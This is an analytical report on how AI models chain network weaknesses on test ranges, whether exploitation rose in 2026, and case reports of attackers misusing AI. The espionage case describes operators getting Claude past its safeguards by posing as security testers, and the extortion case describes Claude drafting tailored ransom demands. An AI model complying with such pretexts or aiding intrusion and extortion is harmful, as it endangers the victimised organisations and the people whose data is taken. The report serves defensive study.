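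A working exploit leads almost directly to harm when the target is a *smart contract*, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency, because the attacker can often take the money. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Even in this test, the researchers had selected contracts known to contain both a flaw and money.

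Elsewhere, an exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine or one program. The attacker still has to choose a target, deliver the exploit and find something valuable afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes testing Astra on part of this problem in a simulated company network with no planted way in.

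## Tests of AI models at chaining weaknesses through a network

An intruder who controls one machine usually has to get through several others to reach anything valuable. Choosing a route depends more on how the weaknesses combine than on any single weakness.

### How small weaknesses combine

Suppose a company's network has three minor weaknesses:

- Every employee's account can read a shared folder that only the IT staff need.
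- A script in that folder contains the password for a backup program.
- The backup program has permission to read the customer database, although its job is to back up email.

Somebody reviewing these three misconfigurations one at a time might reasonably give each a low priority. The folder holds no customer data, the password doesn't work from outside the company, and outsiders can't reach the backup program. But anyone who takes over an intern's account can combine the weaknesses, which is called *chaining*, to get the password from the folder and then the customer records from the database.

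A person or program has to work out what each setting allows given all the others to see the route. This can also show that a weakness matters less than it seemed. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI agent rechecked 9,967 high-severity warnings about cloud systems and changed the rating of 75% of them. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the component that triggered the warning.

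Researchers were computing such routes long before language models. An *attack graph* is a diagram in which each point is something an attacker might control, and each arrow is a weakness that leads from one point to another. The example above has four points (the intern's account, the folder, the backup program and the database) and three arrows. *RangeFactory* (2026), a paper on building simulated networks, cites an early program from 2005, MulVAL, as a "logic-based network security analyzer". Such a program applies rules like "if the attacker controls machine A, A can connect to B, and B has a flaw that works over the network, then the attacker can control B". It repeats this until it can draw no more conclusions. A defender can then see which repairs would cut off the most routes.

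The search is fairly easy. In *Incalmo*, a study of AI attacks on simulated networks, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found that trying every possible path was fast enough for networks with hundreds of points. Getting an accurate graph is harder. Singer and colleagues note that existing tools often assume complete knowledge of the network in advance. A defender may have that knowledge, but an intruder starts with almost none.

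Language models help mainly with this problem. They can read a script, an old email or a half-finished manual and identify a usable connection, whereas an attack-graph program needs the same information in a fixed format. They can also change course when a step fails. In a 2025 exercise that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ready-made tool for getting past a Windows security feature. The tool sometimes failed, and in one run the model switched to another known method. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Opus 4 was also much better at adapting instead of persisting with a failed approach.

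### Where earlier models failed

Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, including one based on Equifax's. An attacker could take over every network using known flaws and misconfigurations, without discovering a new software flaw. An attack succeeded if it reached at least one important machine or set of data. The best existing system they tried, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions an expert helped write, succeeded in only 3 of the 40 networks.

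To find out why, the researchers compared logs from some of these attacks with correct solutions. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the actions were unrelated to any route to the target. Of the relevant actions, 6% to 41% used the wrong commands. One such mistake could ruin an attack, since a model that fails to get into a machine can't reach the parts of the network behind it. The models also had trouble keeping track of what they had learned. In one run, a single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths to the text the model was working from.

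Singer and colleagues then had the language model choose only the broad steps, such as which machine to try next, while conventional software carried them out. Other programs kept a record of the network and suggested possible routes. With this support, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Each successful attack took less than an hour and cost at most $15 in model use. Even a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of the networks.

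The improvement from 3 networks to 37 required no new flaw or better model, so the bottleneck for these models was turning known weaknesses into a complete attack. The result doesn't show that path choice alone was the bottleneck, because the support also improved execution and memory, and an attack-graph program did some of the planning. Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, also cautions that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require other tools.

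Later models needed less help. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed in a minority of the networks using only standard open-source tools. In the Equifax simulation, it stole all the personal records. It recognized the published flaw immediately and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up, which Sonnet 4 had failed to do in at least one earlier run. So some of the progress on these networks came from better execution rather than better choice of route.

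Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest breakdown of failures by cause in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* They tested five AI systems on web challenges, single machines and a small network, and two researchers sorted 200 failed attempts.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or lack of knowledge | 16% |
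| Forgetting earlier discoveries | 18% |
| Committing too early to one route | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and acting | 12% |
| Completing separate steps but failing to join them | 12% |

The first two causes, which better tools or instructions can fix, account for 42% of the failures, and the other four, which concern planning and memory, account for 58%. The proportions depended heavily on the length of the attack. Better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but only 21% on a network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps.

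Deng and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to have the system estimate each route's difficulty so that it could abandon unpromising ones sooner. The rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate from missing tools and knowledge stayed the same. This is probably the best direct evidence that choosing routes well makes a difference on its own, although the researchers were testing their own system and the largest network had only five machines.

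In February 2026, attacks requiring creative new techniques were judged to be beyond the models of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading systems missed hidden ways in, varied a lot between runs, and struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in. Newer models have done much better on both counts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

A *cyber range* is a simulated network where people can safely test attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from three of them since April 2026.

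| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
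| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best, Opus 4.6.

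Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If each step has the same chance *p* of success and the attacker can't retry, then

chance of completing *n* steps = pⁿ.

Finishing all 32 steps in three runs out of ten corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step. Finishing in six out of ten, as the newer version of Mythos Preview did, corresponds to about 98.4%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry. With ten runs each, some of the difference may also be luck. But a model could complete twice as many attacks just by making fewer mistakes at each step, without getting better at choosing a route.

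Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that both ranges are undefended and that the models start with access to the network.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy had no planted way in and followed many recommended security practices. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research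 systems, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73 million tokens (the units in which models process text), fewer than the 100 million AISI had allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones.

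Both models did original security research during the test. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI as saying they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real life. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated software protected individual machines, but there were no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security fixes. A misconfigured router gave the models unintended access to protected internal services, so they could reach them without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

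Zero Energy was also small, used no cloud services, and had no real users or neglected old systems. In that last respect it may have been harder to attack than many real companies, where old systems and careless users often give an intruder an easier way in.

### Whether chaining can be separated from discovery

In Singer's networks, the researchers had put the necessary weaknesses in place beforehand, so a route made of known weaknesses always existed. A model had to find and follow one. Tests like these can measure chaining while requiring little or no discovery of new flaws.

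In a well-secured network there may be no such route. Finding a new flaw adds an arrow to the attack graph, and planning finds a way along the arrows. If the company in the earlier example removed the password from its script, the intern's account would no longer lead to the database. A new flaw in the backup program might restore the route, but an equally severe flaw in the cafeteria menu website probably wouldn't. An attacker who understands the network therefore knows which programs are worth searching for new flaws.

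Planning and finding flaws are hard to separate in Zero Energy because the models needed to do both. They had to choose which obstacle to attack, find a way past it, and then decide what to do with the access they gained. A model that was good at finding flaws but bad at planning might waste time on irrelevant programs, while a good planner that couldn't find new flaws might correctly conclude that it had no way forward.

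The router mistake let the models skip the outer machines, the first part of the route, which makes Zero Energy a weaker test of path choice in particular. The result is better evidence that the models can break into hardened services than that they can find their way through a long series of machines. The Last Ones is a better test of the second ability, but its defenses are weak.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week trial of several models on a copy of the institute's own research platform, which was not built as a test of AI. The copy contained no real data, and the models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data and work for less than £150. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

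The route relied on a misconfiguration in how the platform kept its users apart. This is good evidence that AI can help choose a path even when no new software flaw is involved. But nobody had known about the misconfiguration, so the model had to discover it. Counts of new CVEs wouldn't include such a discovery.

In the same exercise, agents that could try attacks on the live copy gave more conclusive results than models that only read the platform's source code. The code-only models reported the most "high" or "critical" problems, but many of these turned out to be less serious or impossible to exploit. In some cases another part of the code already prevented the attack, and the model hadn't checked. An attacker who has stolen a company's code but has no access to its network might therefore get a long list of weaknesses and little idea of which ones can be exploited.

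A real intruder also needs a route that doesn't attract attention. AISI's basic alert system didn't detect the agents' activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Models aren't penalized for setting off alarms in The Last Ones, so the range can't show whether they would choose a quieter route when they need one.

### How much of the improvement comes from planning

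The security company Irregular tests individual skills separately from complete attacks, so its results come closest to answering this question. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well at single tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on both kinds of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
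| Individual network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Individual tasks in evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Sol could already do nearly all the individual network tasks, but Astra's success rate on complete scenarios was more than twice as high. Better planning or better recovery from errors could explain the difference, but greater reliability at each step would be enough by itself. If a scenario had ten equally difficult steps, raising the chance of success at each from 88% to 95% would raise the chance of finishing from about 28% to 60%. Sol's high score on the individual tasks doesn't rule out this explanation, because the scenarios' steps may be harder than those tasks.

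Irregular also found that Astra discovered and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Comparing the two models on Zero Energy therefore can't show whether Sol failed because it chose bad routes, because it couldn't get past the hardened services, or both.

On networks with known weaknesses, finding new flaws can't explain the improvement since 2025, because attacks could succeed without them. Better planning, memory and execution must account for most of it, and Deng's experiment suggests that planning was important. On hardened networks, the ability to find new flaws or invent new techniques seems to matter much more. The published results don't support a percentage for either.

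A direct test would run the same model on the same hardened network under four conditions:

| | No route supplied | Route supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **No exploits supplied** | The model does everything | Tests whether it can get past each obstacle |
| **Exploits supplied** | Tests whether it can find the route | Tests whether it can carry out a known attack |

Sol would be a good model to test because it never solved Zero Energy unaided. If it succeeded when given the techniques Astra discovered, its main limitation was finding techniques. If it succeeded with only a description of Astra's route, its main limitation was choosing a path. If it needed both, the two abilities would be complementary, and it would make little sense to ask which contributes more on that network. Ten runs under each condition would come to about $17,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost.

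Even this would measure only what a model can do alone. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, who might already have attack-graph software and years of experience with similar networks. A model might improve such a person's choice of path only slightly, even if it can complete the whole attack by itself.

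## Whether exploitation rose as AI found more flaws

Laboratory tests show what AI models can do, but real attacks may not change in the same way. The year 2026 offers a rough natural experiment, because AI tools suddenly made flaws much easier to find. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, they should have begun exploiting many more.

If AI finds flaws for attackers, they should exploit more zero-days. If it writes exploits for them, they should exploit more known flaws, and do so sooner. If it helps them choose victims, the number of exploited flaws might not change, because an attacker who switches to richer companies can keep using the same exploit.

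### How much discovery grew

The number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on research by Google's threat intelligence team. Some software makers saw much larger jumps. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft fixed 622 that month, three times the record it had set in June.

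AI probably explains much of this growth, but not all of it. Garrity (2026) found in *The First CVE Wave* that CVE entries from GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, had risen by 476%. No single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them, so the rise didn't come from one company testing one tool. However, according to Zero Day Clock (a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws), more organizations can now issue CVE entries, which raises the total even if nobody finds more flaws.

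Figures for the first half of 2026 also include only two or three months in which the strongest tools were in use. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving Mythos Preview to selected partners, began in April. Microsoft and OpenAI announced similar efforts in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

### VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026

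In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Garrity's summary of the same research, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, gives the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws as 1.4%, down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025.

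The falling ratio doesn't mean that attackers became less active. It would have halved if publications had doubled while attackers exploited as many flaws as before. The ratio also compares different sets of flaws, since 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year.

Garrity's count of quick exploitation avoids this problem. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days. The corresponding figures were 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, so the number barely changed even though thousands more flaws became public.

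Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, similarly found that published CVEs were up 49% from the year before and known exploited flaws were up 13%. Of the exploited flaws it counted for 2026, 46% dated from 2025 or earlier.

These figures fit the view that attackers already had more published flaws than they could use. They don't show what would happen if only attackers had the best flaw-finding models, because in 2026 defenders mostly got those models first.

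### Whether attackers prefer flaws that AI found

Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited at least partly to AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same as the overall rate of 1.4%.

Fourteen is a small number, so the true rate could be quite different. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of flaws and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of

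(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With 14 of 1,061 AI-credited flaws exploited, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Attackers might therefore exploit these flaws over 50% more often than others, or only a little more than half as often.

The comparison with 1.4% is also slightly unfair, because the AI-credited flaws seem to be nearly all recent, while the 1.4% includes exploitation of flaws that had been public for years. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 CVEs appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 of those within 31 days. They exploited at most 347 by the end of June, because only 347 of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for a year or less. The rate for all recent flaws was therefore between 0.6% and 1%. Attackers may have exploited AI-credited flaws rather more often than that, though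 the interval is wide enough to allow for no difference.

Attackers may have more reason to exploit the flaws AI finds. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is mostly because defenders tend to have AI check the most sensitive software.

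The 1.3% measures how often attackers exploit flaws that defenders found and published, not how often attackers find flaws with AI. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, explains that the 1,061 flaws come from Garrity's list of discoveries credited to Anthropic and from a research project at Berkeley. Most come from people who report flaws so that the maker can fix them. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI doesn't claim credit for it. If investigators later find the flaw by studying the attack, the CVE entry will probably credit them.

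### The Glasswing tally

Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing. By Garrity's tally, 126 of them had led to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those CVEs. That is an exploitation rate of 0.8%, but one case in 126 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 4%.

Garrity's tally probably misses some flaws. Mozilla alone credited Mythos Preview with 271 fixes in a single Firefox release, so either one CVE often covers several fixes or the tally is incomplete. Anthropic's public ledger of findings had 1,611 entries when it opened in May and had not grown since. By July 21, developers had released fixes for only 27 of those entries, and more than 150 were past Anthropic's deadline for disclosing them.

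Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence so far. That seems fair of the damage done by mid-2026, but the tally is weak evidence about the danger. Nearly all the findings were still secret, and an attacker can't exploit a secret flaw without finding it independently. One would expect a low tally whether Glasswing was working as Anthropic intended or most of the findings were unimportant.

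### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) points to a much larger change. According to Markovic's account, the group recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The average number of zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
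|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws (the difference) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Flaws Google rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Flaws with any other rating | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The total rose by 67%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth of almost 100%, which may be based on a different comparison. The figures in the third and fifth rows come from subtraction, on the assumption that all the zero-days and High Risk flaws are among the exploited flaws Google counted.

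On that assumption, attackers used about two and a half times as many known flaws per month as in 2025. Because Google rounded the zero-day averages, the multiple could be between 2 and 3.4. Known flaws account for about four of the seven extra flaws exploited each month, and zero-days for the other three. Google attributes the growth to rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That is right about the larger part of the rise, but zero-day use also rose substantially, by more than a third.

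Exploitation of High Risk flaws rose fourfold, while exploitation of all other flaws didn't change. Google defines High Risk flaws as those that attackers can exploit reliably, often on a wide scale, with a direct effect on the victim's security. A larger supply of flaws probably can't explain the rise by itself, because disclosures only roughly doubled and AI-credited flaws were no more likely than others to be rated above Medium (about 3% in both groups). However, analysts may rate a flaw more highly once they know that attackers are using it.

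Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn fixes and public descriptions of flaws into exploits more quickly. This would fit the laboratory tests, in which exploitation improved more clearly than discovery. But better choice of flaws could produce a similar pattern, because an attacker who can sort through twice as many new flaws can ignore the mediocre ones. The counts don't show whether an attacker picked a better flaw or gained the ability to write an exploit for it.

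Flaws that defenders discover can add to the number exploited, as happened with one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A defender's AI research agent, Hacktron, found the flaw, which became public in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within a week. The attackers didn't need their own AI to find it.

### Why the two counts disagree

VulnCheck found 10% more exploited flaws and Google found 67% more, but they counted different things. Greig reports that Google included only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, so its count would leave out an old flaw that attackers first exploited in 2026. VulnCheck counted flaws of any age. Google's period also runs through July and August, when disclosures first passed 10,000 a month.

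The lists differ even more in how much they cover. VulnCheck's entries for the first half of 2026 came from 79 sources, and a third of the entries concern software for running websites, especially add-ons for WordPress. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 exploited flaws for the same six months and found only 82 on CISA's list. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 counted 43 exploited flaws in the third quarter, but included only those of high or critical severity.

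| List | Period in 2026 | Newly exploited flaws | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | January to June | 82 | 14 |
| Rapid7 (high and critical severity) | July to September | 43 | 14 |
| Google (disclosed in the same period) | January to August | 141 | 18 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 | 40 |
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 83 |
| Zero Day Clock (several lists combined) | January to August | 674 | 84 |

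The absolute increases were similar. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's monthly average rose by about 9 flaws and Google's rose by 7. Seven more flaws a month raised Google's small count by 67% but would raise VulnCheck's by only about 10%. The two lists may not have added the same flaws, but the results would be compatible if attackers had become much quicker to use a small group of serious new flaws and had treated the rest roughly as before.

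VulnCheck's broad list is better than Google's for judging whether criminals who attack websites in bulk have changed their behavior. Google's count is probably closer to what a large company or government has to worry about, but it includes only 10 to 18 flaws a month, so a few busy weeks can change it a lot.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Its full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks the figures down by how long each flaw had been public. Halving the 2025 totals makes them comparable with those for the first half of 2026.

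| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years | 46 | 56 |
| 2 to 4 years | 59 | 37 |
| More than 4 years | 56 | 55 |

The largest proportional change is in the second row, where exploitation that began between one day and a month after publication nearly doubled. This agrees with Google's finding about known flaws. The increase is harder to see in Garrity's summary because it combines this row with the first, which fell slightly. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate hadn't changed, about 52 of the row's 155 cases over the eighteen months would have fallen in the first half of 2026, give or take 12, but the actual number was 75.

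Part of the change would have happened even if attackers had behaved as before. With roughly 50% more new flaws and the same chance of exploiting each one, they would have exploited about 60 instead of 40. The increase in new flaws also lowers the median age of exploited flaws, because a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is young. So attackers seem to have sped up somewhat, but by less than the fall from 120 days to 80 suggests.

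The first row covers flaws exploited before their CVE entries were published. It can include flaws that already had a fix, because a maker may release one weeks before anybody publishes the CVE entry, so it isn't a count of zero-days, although people often treat it as one. This may be one reason why VulnCheck's figure fell while Google's count of zero-days rose.

Other measures of speed show a much larger change. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches, found in its yearly M-Trends report that the average time to exploitation had fallen from 63 days in 2018 to below zero, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This means that exploitation now comes before the fix on average. IT Brief New Zealand (2026) reports that Zero Day Clock's average was minus 8 hours on July 23, 2026, compared with 21.5 days for 2025. Rapid7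 found an average of three days for severe flaws, with 71% of exploitation beginning within a week.

The average can be negative even when most of the flaws were exploited after disclosure. IT Brief New Zealand therefore misreads a negative average when it concludes that most exploited flaws are zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after disclosure and one flaw 100 days before. The average is minus 1 day, although nine of the ten flaws were already public. In practice, one flaw that a spy kept secret for years can outweigh dozens that criminals exploited only after disclosure. The median is much less sensitive to such cases.

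How fast exploitation appears also depends on which flaws are counted. Zero Day Clock's zero-day share was above 80% in July, while only 23% of VulnCheck's flaws showed exploitation by the day of publication. A measure that includes only recently disclosed flaws can't include any first exploited two years after disclosure, so it will always make exploitation look fast. Mandiant's average had also been falling for years before Mythos Preview existed, so the models of 2026 didn't cause most of that decline.

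### How intruders first get in

A count of exploited flaws doesn't show how many organizations attackers broke into, but a yearly report on data breaches from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, helps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% the year before. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as a starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years.

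Exploitation's share of breaches can rise because exploitation increases, because other breaches decrease, or both. Starting from 20 breaches that began with exploitation and 80 that didn't, the share would reach 31% if exploitation rose by 80%, to 36, and other breaches stayed at 80. It would also reach 31% if exploitation stayed at 20 and other breaches fell to about 45.

The newest models can't have caused the change. Verizon's data covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and that period ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to companies falling behind on repairs than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The average time to fix a flaw had grown by almost two weeks. Slow repairs help attackers even if they get no better at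 finding or choosing flaws.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions the company investigated in 2025 and had been the most common starting point for six years in a row. Verizon now reports almost the same share, but only Verizon saw a recent change in the most common starting point. Their samples differ, since Mandiant draws on its own investigations of targeted attacks and Verizon combines data from many contributors. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the full text of Mandiant's report, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures, not directly to AI.

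### What the counts leave out

None of the lists of exploited flaws records whether the attacker used AI. Rapid7 found that AI had an operational role in the activity described in 8% of the threat reports it tracked. In the documented cases, people chose the targets and objectives, while AI helped with tactical decisions and carrying out the attack. These cases would be fairly direct evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps attackers choose victims if the research before an attack left more traces for investigators to find.

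Attackers also keep some flaws secret, and these enter the lists of exploited flaws only after somebody notices an attack. Google found one zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, but nobody can estimate how many similar ones remain undiscovered. The lists are therefore least reliable as a record of attacks by spies, who probably gain most from new flaws.

Detection is patchy even for ordinary attacks. VulnCheck's decoy machines detected activity against only 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock reports that one network of decoy machines has recorded attacks on about a quarter of known exploited flaws. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products. If AI were helping attackers break into phones and laptops, these decoys would probably not detect it.

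Evidence of exploitation often arrives months after a flaw becomes public, so most of the flaws disclosed during the July and August surge had little time to appear on any list of exploited flaws before Google's period ended. The count of 14 exploited flaws among the 1,061 credited to AI will almost certainly rise, and so will the count for other flaws of the same age. A fair comparison would follow both groups for the same length of time, which won't be possible for the summer's flaws until well into 2027.

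The count of exploited flaws leaves out the number of victims, which is its biggest omission for the question of choosing targets. If AI let a gang attack ten times as many companies with an exploit it already had, the count wouldn't change because the flaw would already be on the list.

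## Reports of attackers caught using AI

The company that supplied the AI can sometimes tell whether an attacker used it, which a list of exploited flaws doesn't show. Anthropic and Google investigate people who misuse their models and publish some of the cases. These cases show whether an attacker used AI to find a flaw, choose which flaw to exploit, choose victims, find a route through a network or sort stolen data.

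### Extortion based on stolen accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from organizations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal seems to have chosen victims crudely. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, and the criminal attacked organizations that turned out to be exposed, which Anthropic calls "opportunistic targeting". The victims ranged from emergency services to religious institutions, which doesn't look like a careful selection of those most likely to pay. Anthropic also concludes that AI made strategic decisions about targeting, but the criminal had given the model written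 instructions that included rules for prioritizing targets.

AI contributed more after the break-ins. The criminal used it to identify important machines, collect passwords and decide which data to copy. Claude analyzed the victims' financial records to set the ransom, and wrote demands that cited each victim's figures and the regulations it might have broken. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organization with selling its data or threatening the individuals named in it. This is close to what Carlini and colleagues had predicted about models reading stolen files.

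Most of the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and a few were higher. These amounts were fairly ordinary compared with those in the Dutch police data. It was more unusual for one criminal to tailor demands to so many organizations in a month. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid, so readers can't tell whether the model set the amounts well. They also can't judge the original ransom note and profit plan, because the report includes only simulations of them.

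### Espionage against targets that people chose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated operation, which the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

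People picked the targets. An operator entered a target's name, and the group's software split the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defenses. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In an example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People accounted for about 3% to 5% of the combined time in each case.

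But "tactical work" leaves out the choice of victims, which may matter a lot even if it takes only a minute. If the operators had picked 30 companies at random, Claude would have done the same share of the work, but the group would have learned almost nothing useful.

Claude chose routes through the victims' networks by mapping them, working out which stolen passwords opened which systems, and identifying the databases worth reaching. It also sorted the data it copied by intelligence value. People still had to approve the use of stolen passwords and the final theft of data.

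Anthropic says that Claude discovered vulnerabilities in the victims' systems, but doesn't report that any were zero-days. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and did little advanced exploit development. Claude seems to have looked for weak points in particular victims' systems rather than new flaws in widely used software.

The model's output also sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information labeled as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

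### A zero-day that Google thinks AI helped build

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) makes the clearest claim that criminals have used AI to find a new flaw. Google found that criminals had a zero-day exploit and were planning to use it on a large scale. The flaw was in a popular open-source program for administering computers over the web, and it let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Google told the program's maker, which released a fix.

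Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's code was unusually tidy, with textbook-style explanations and an invented CVSS severity score, which are typical of a language model.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The program's developer had built in a mistaken assumption about what to trust, and conventional tools tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and mishandled input. That makes AI discovery more plausible, but people find flaws of this kind too. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it presumably couldn't check a record of their requests.

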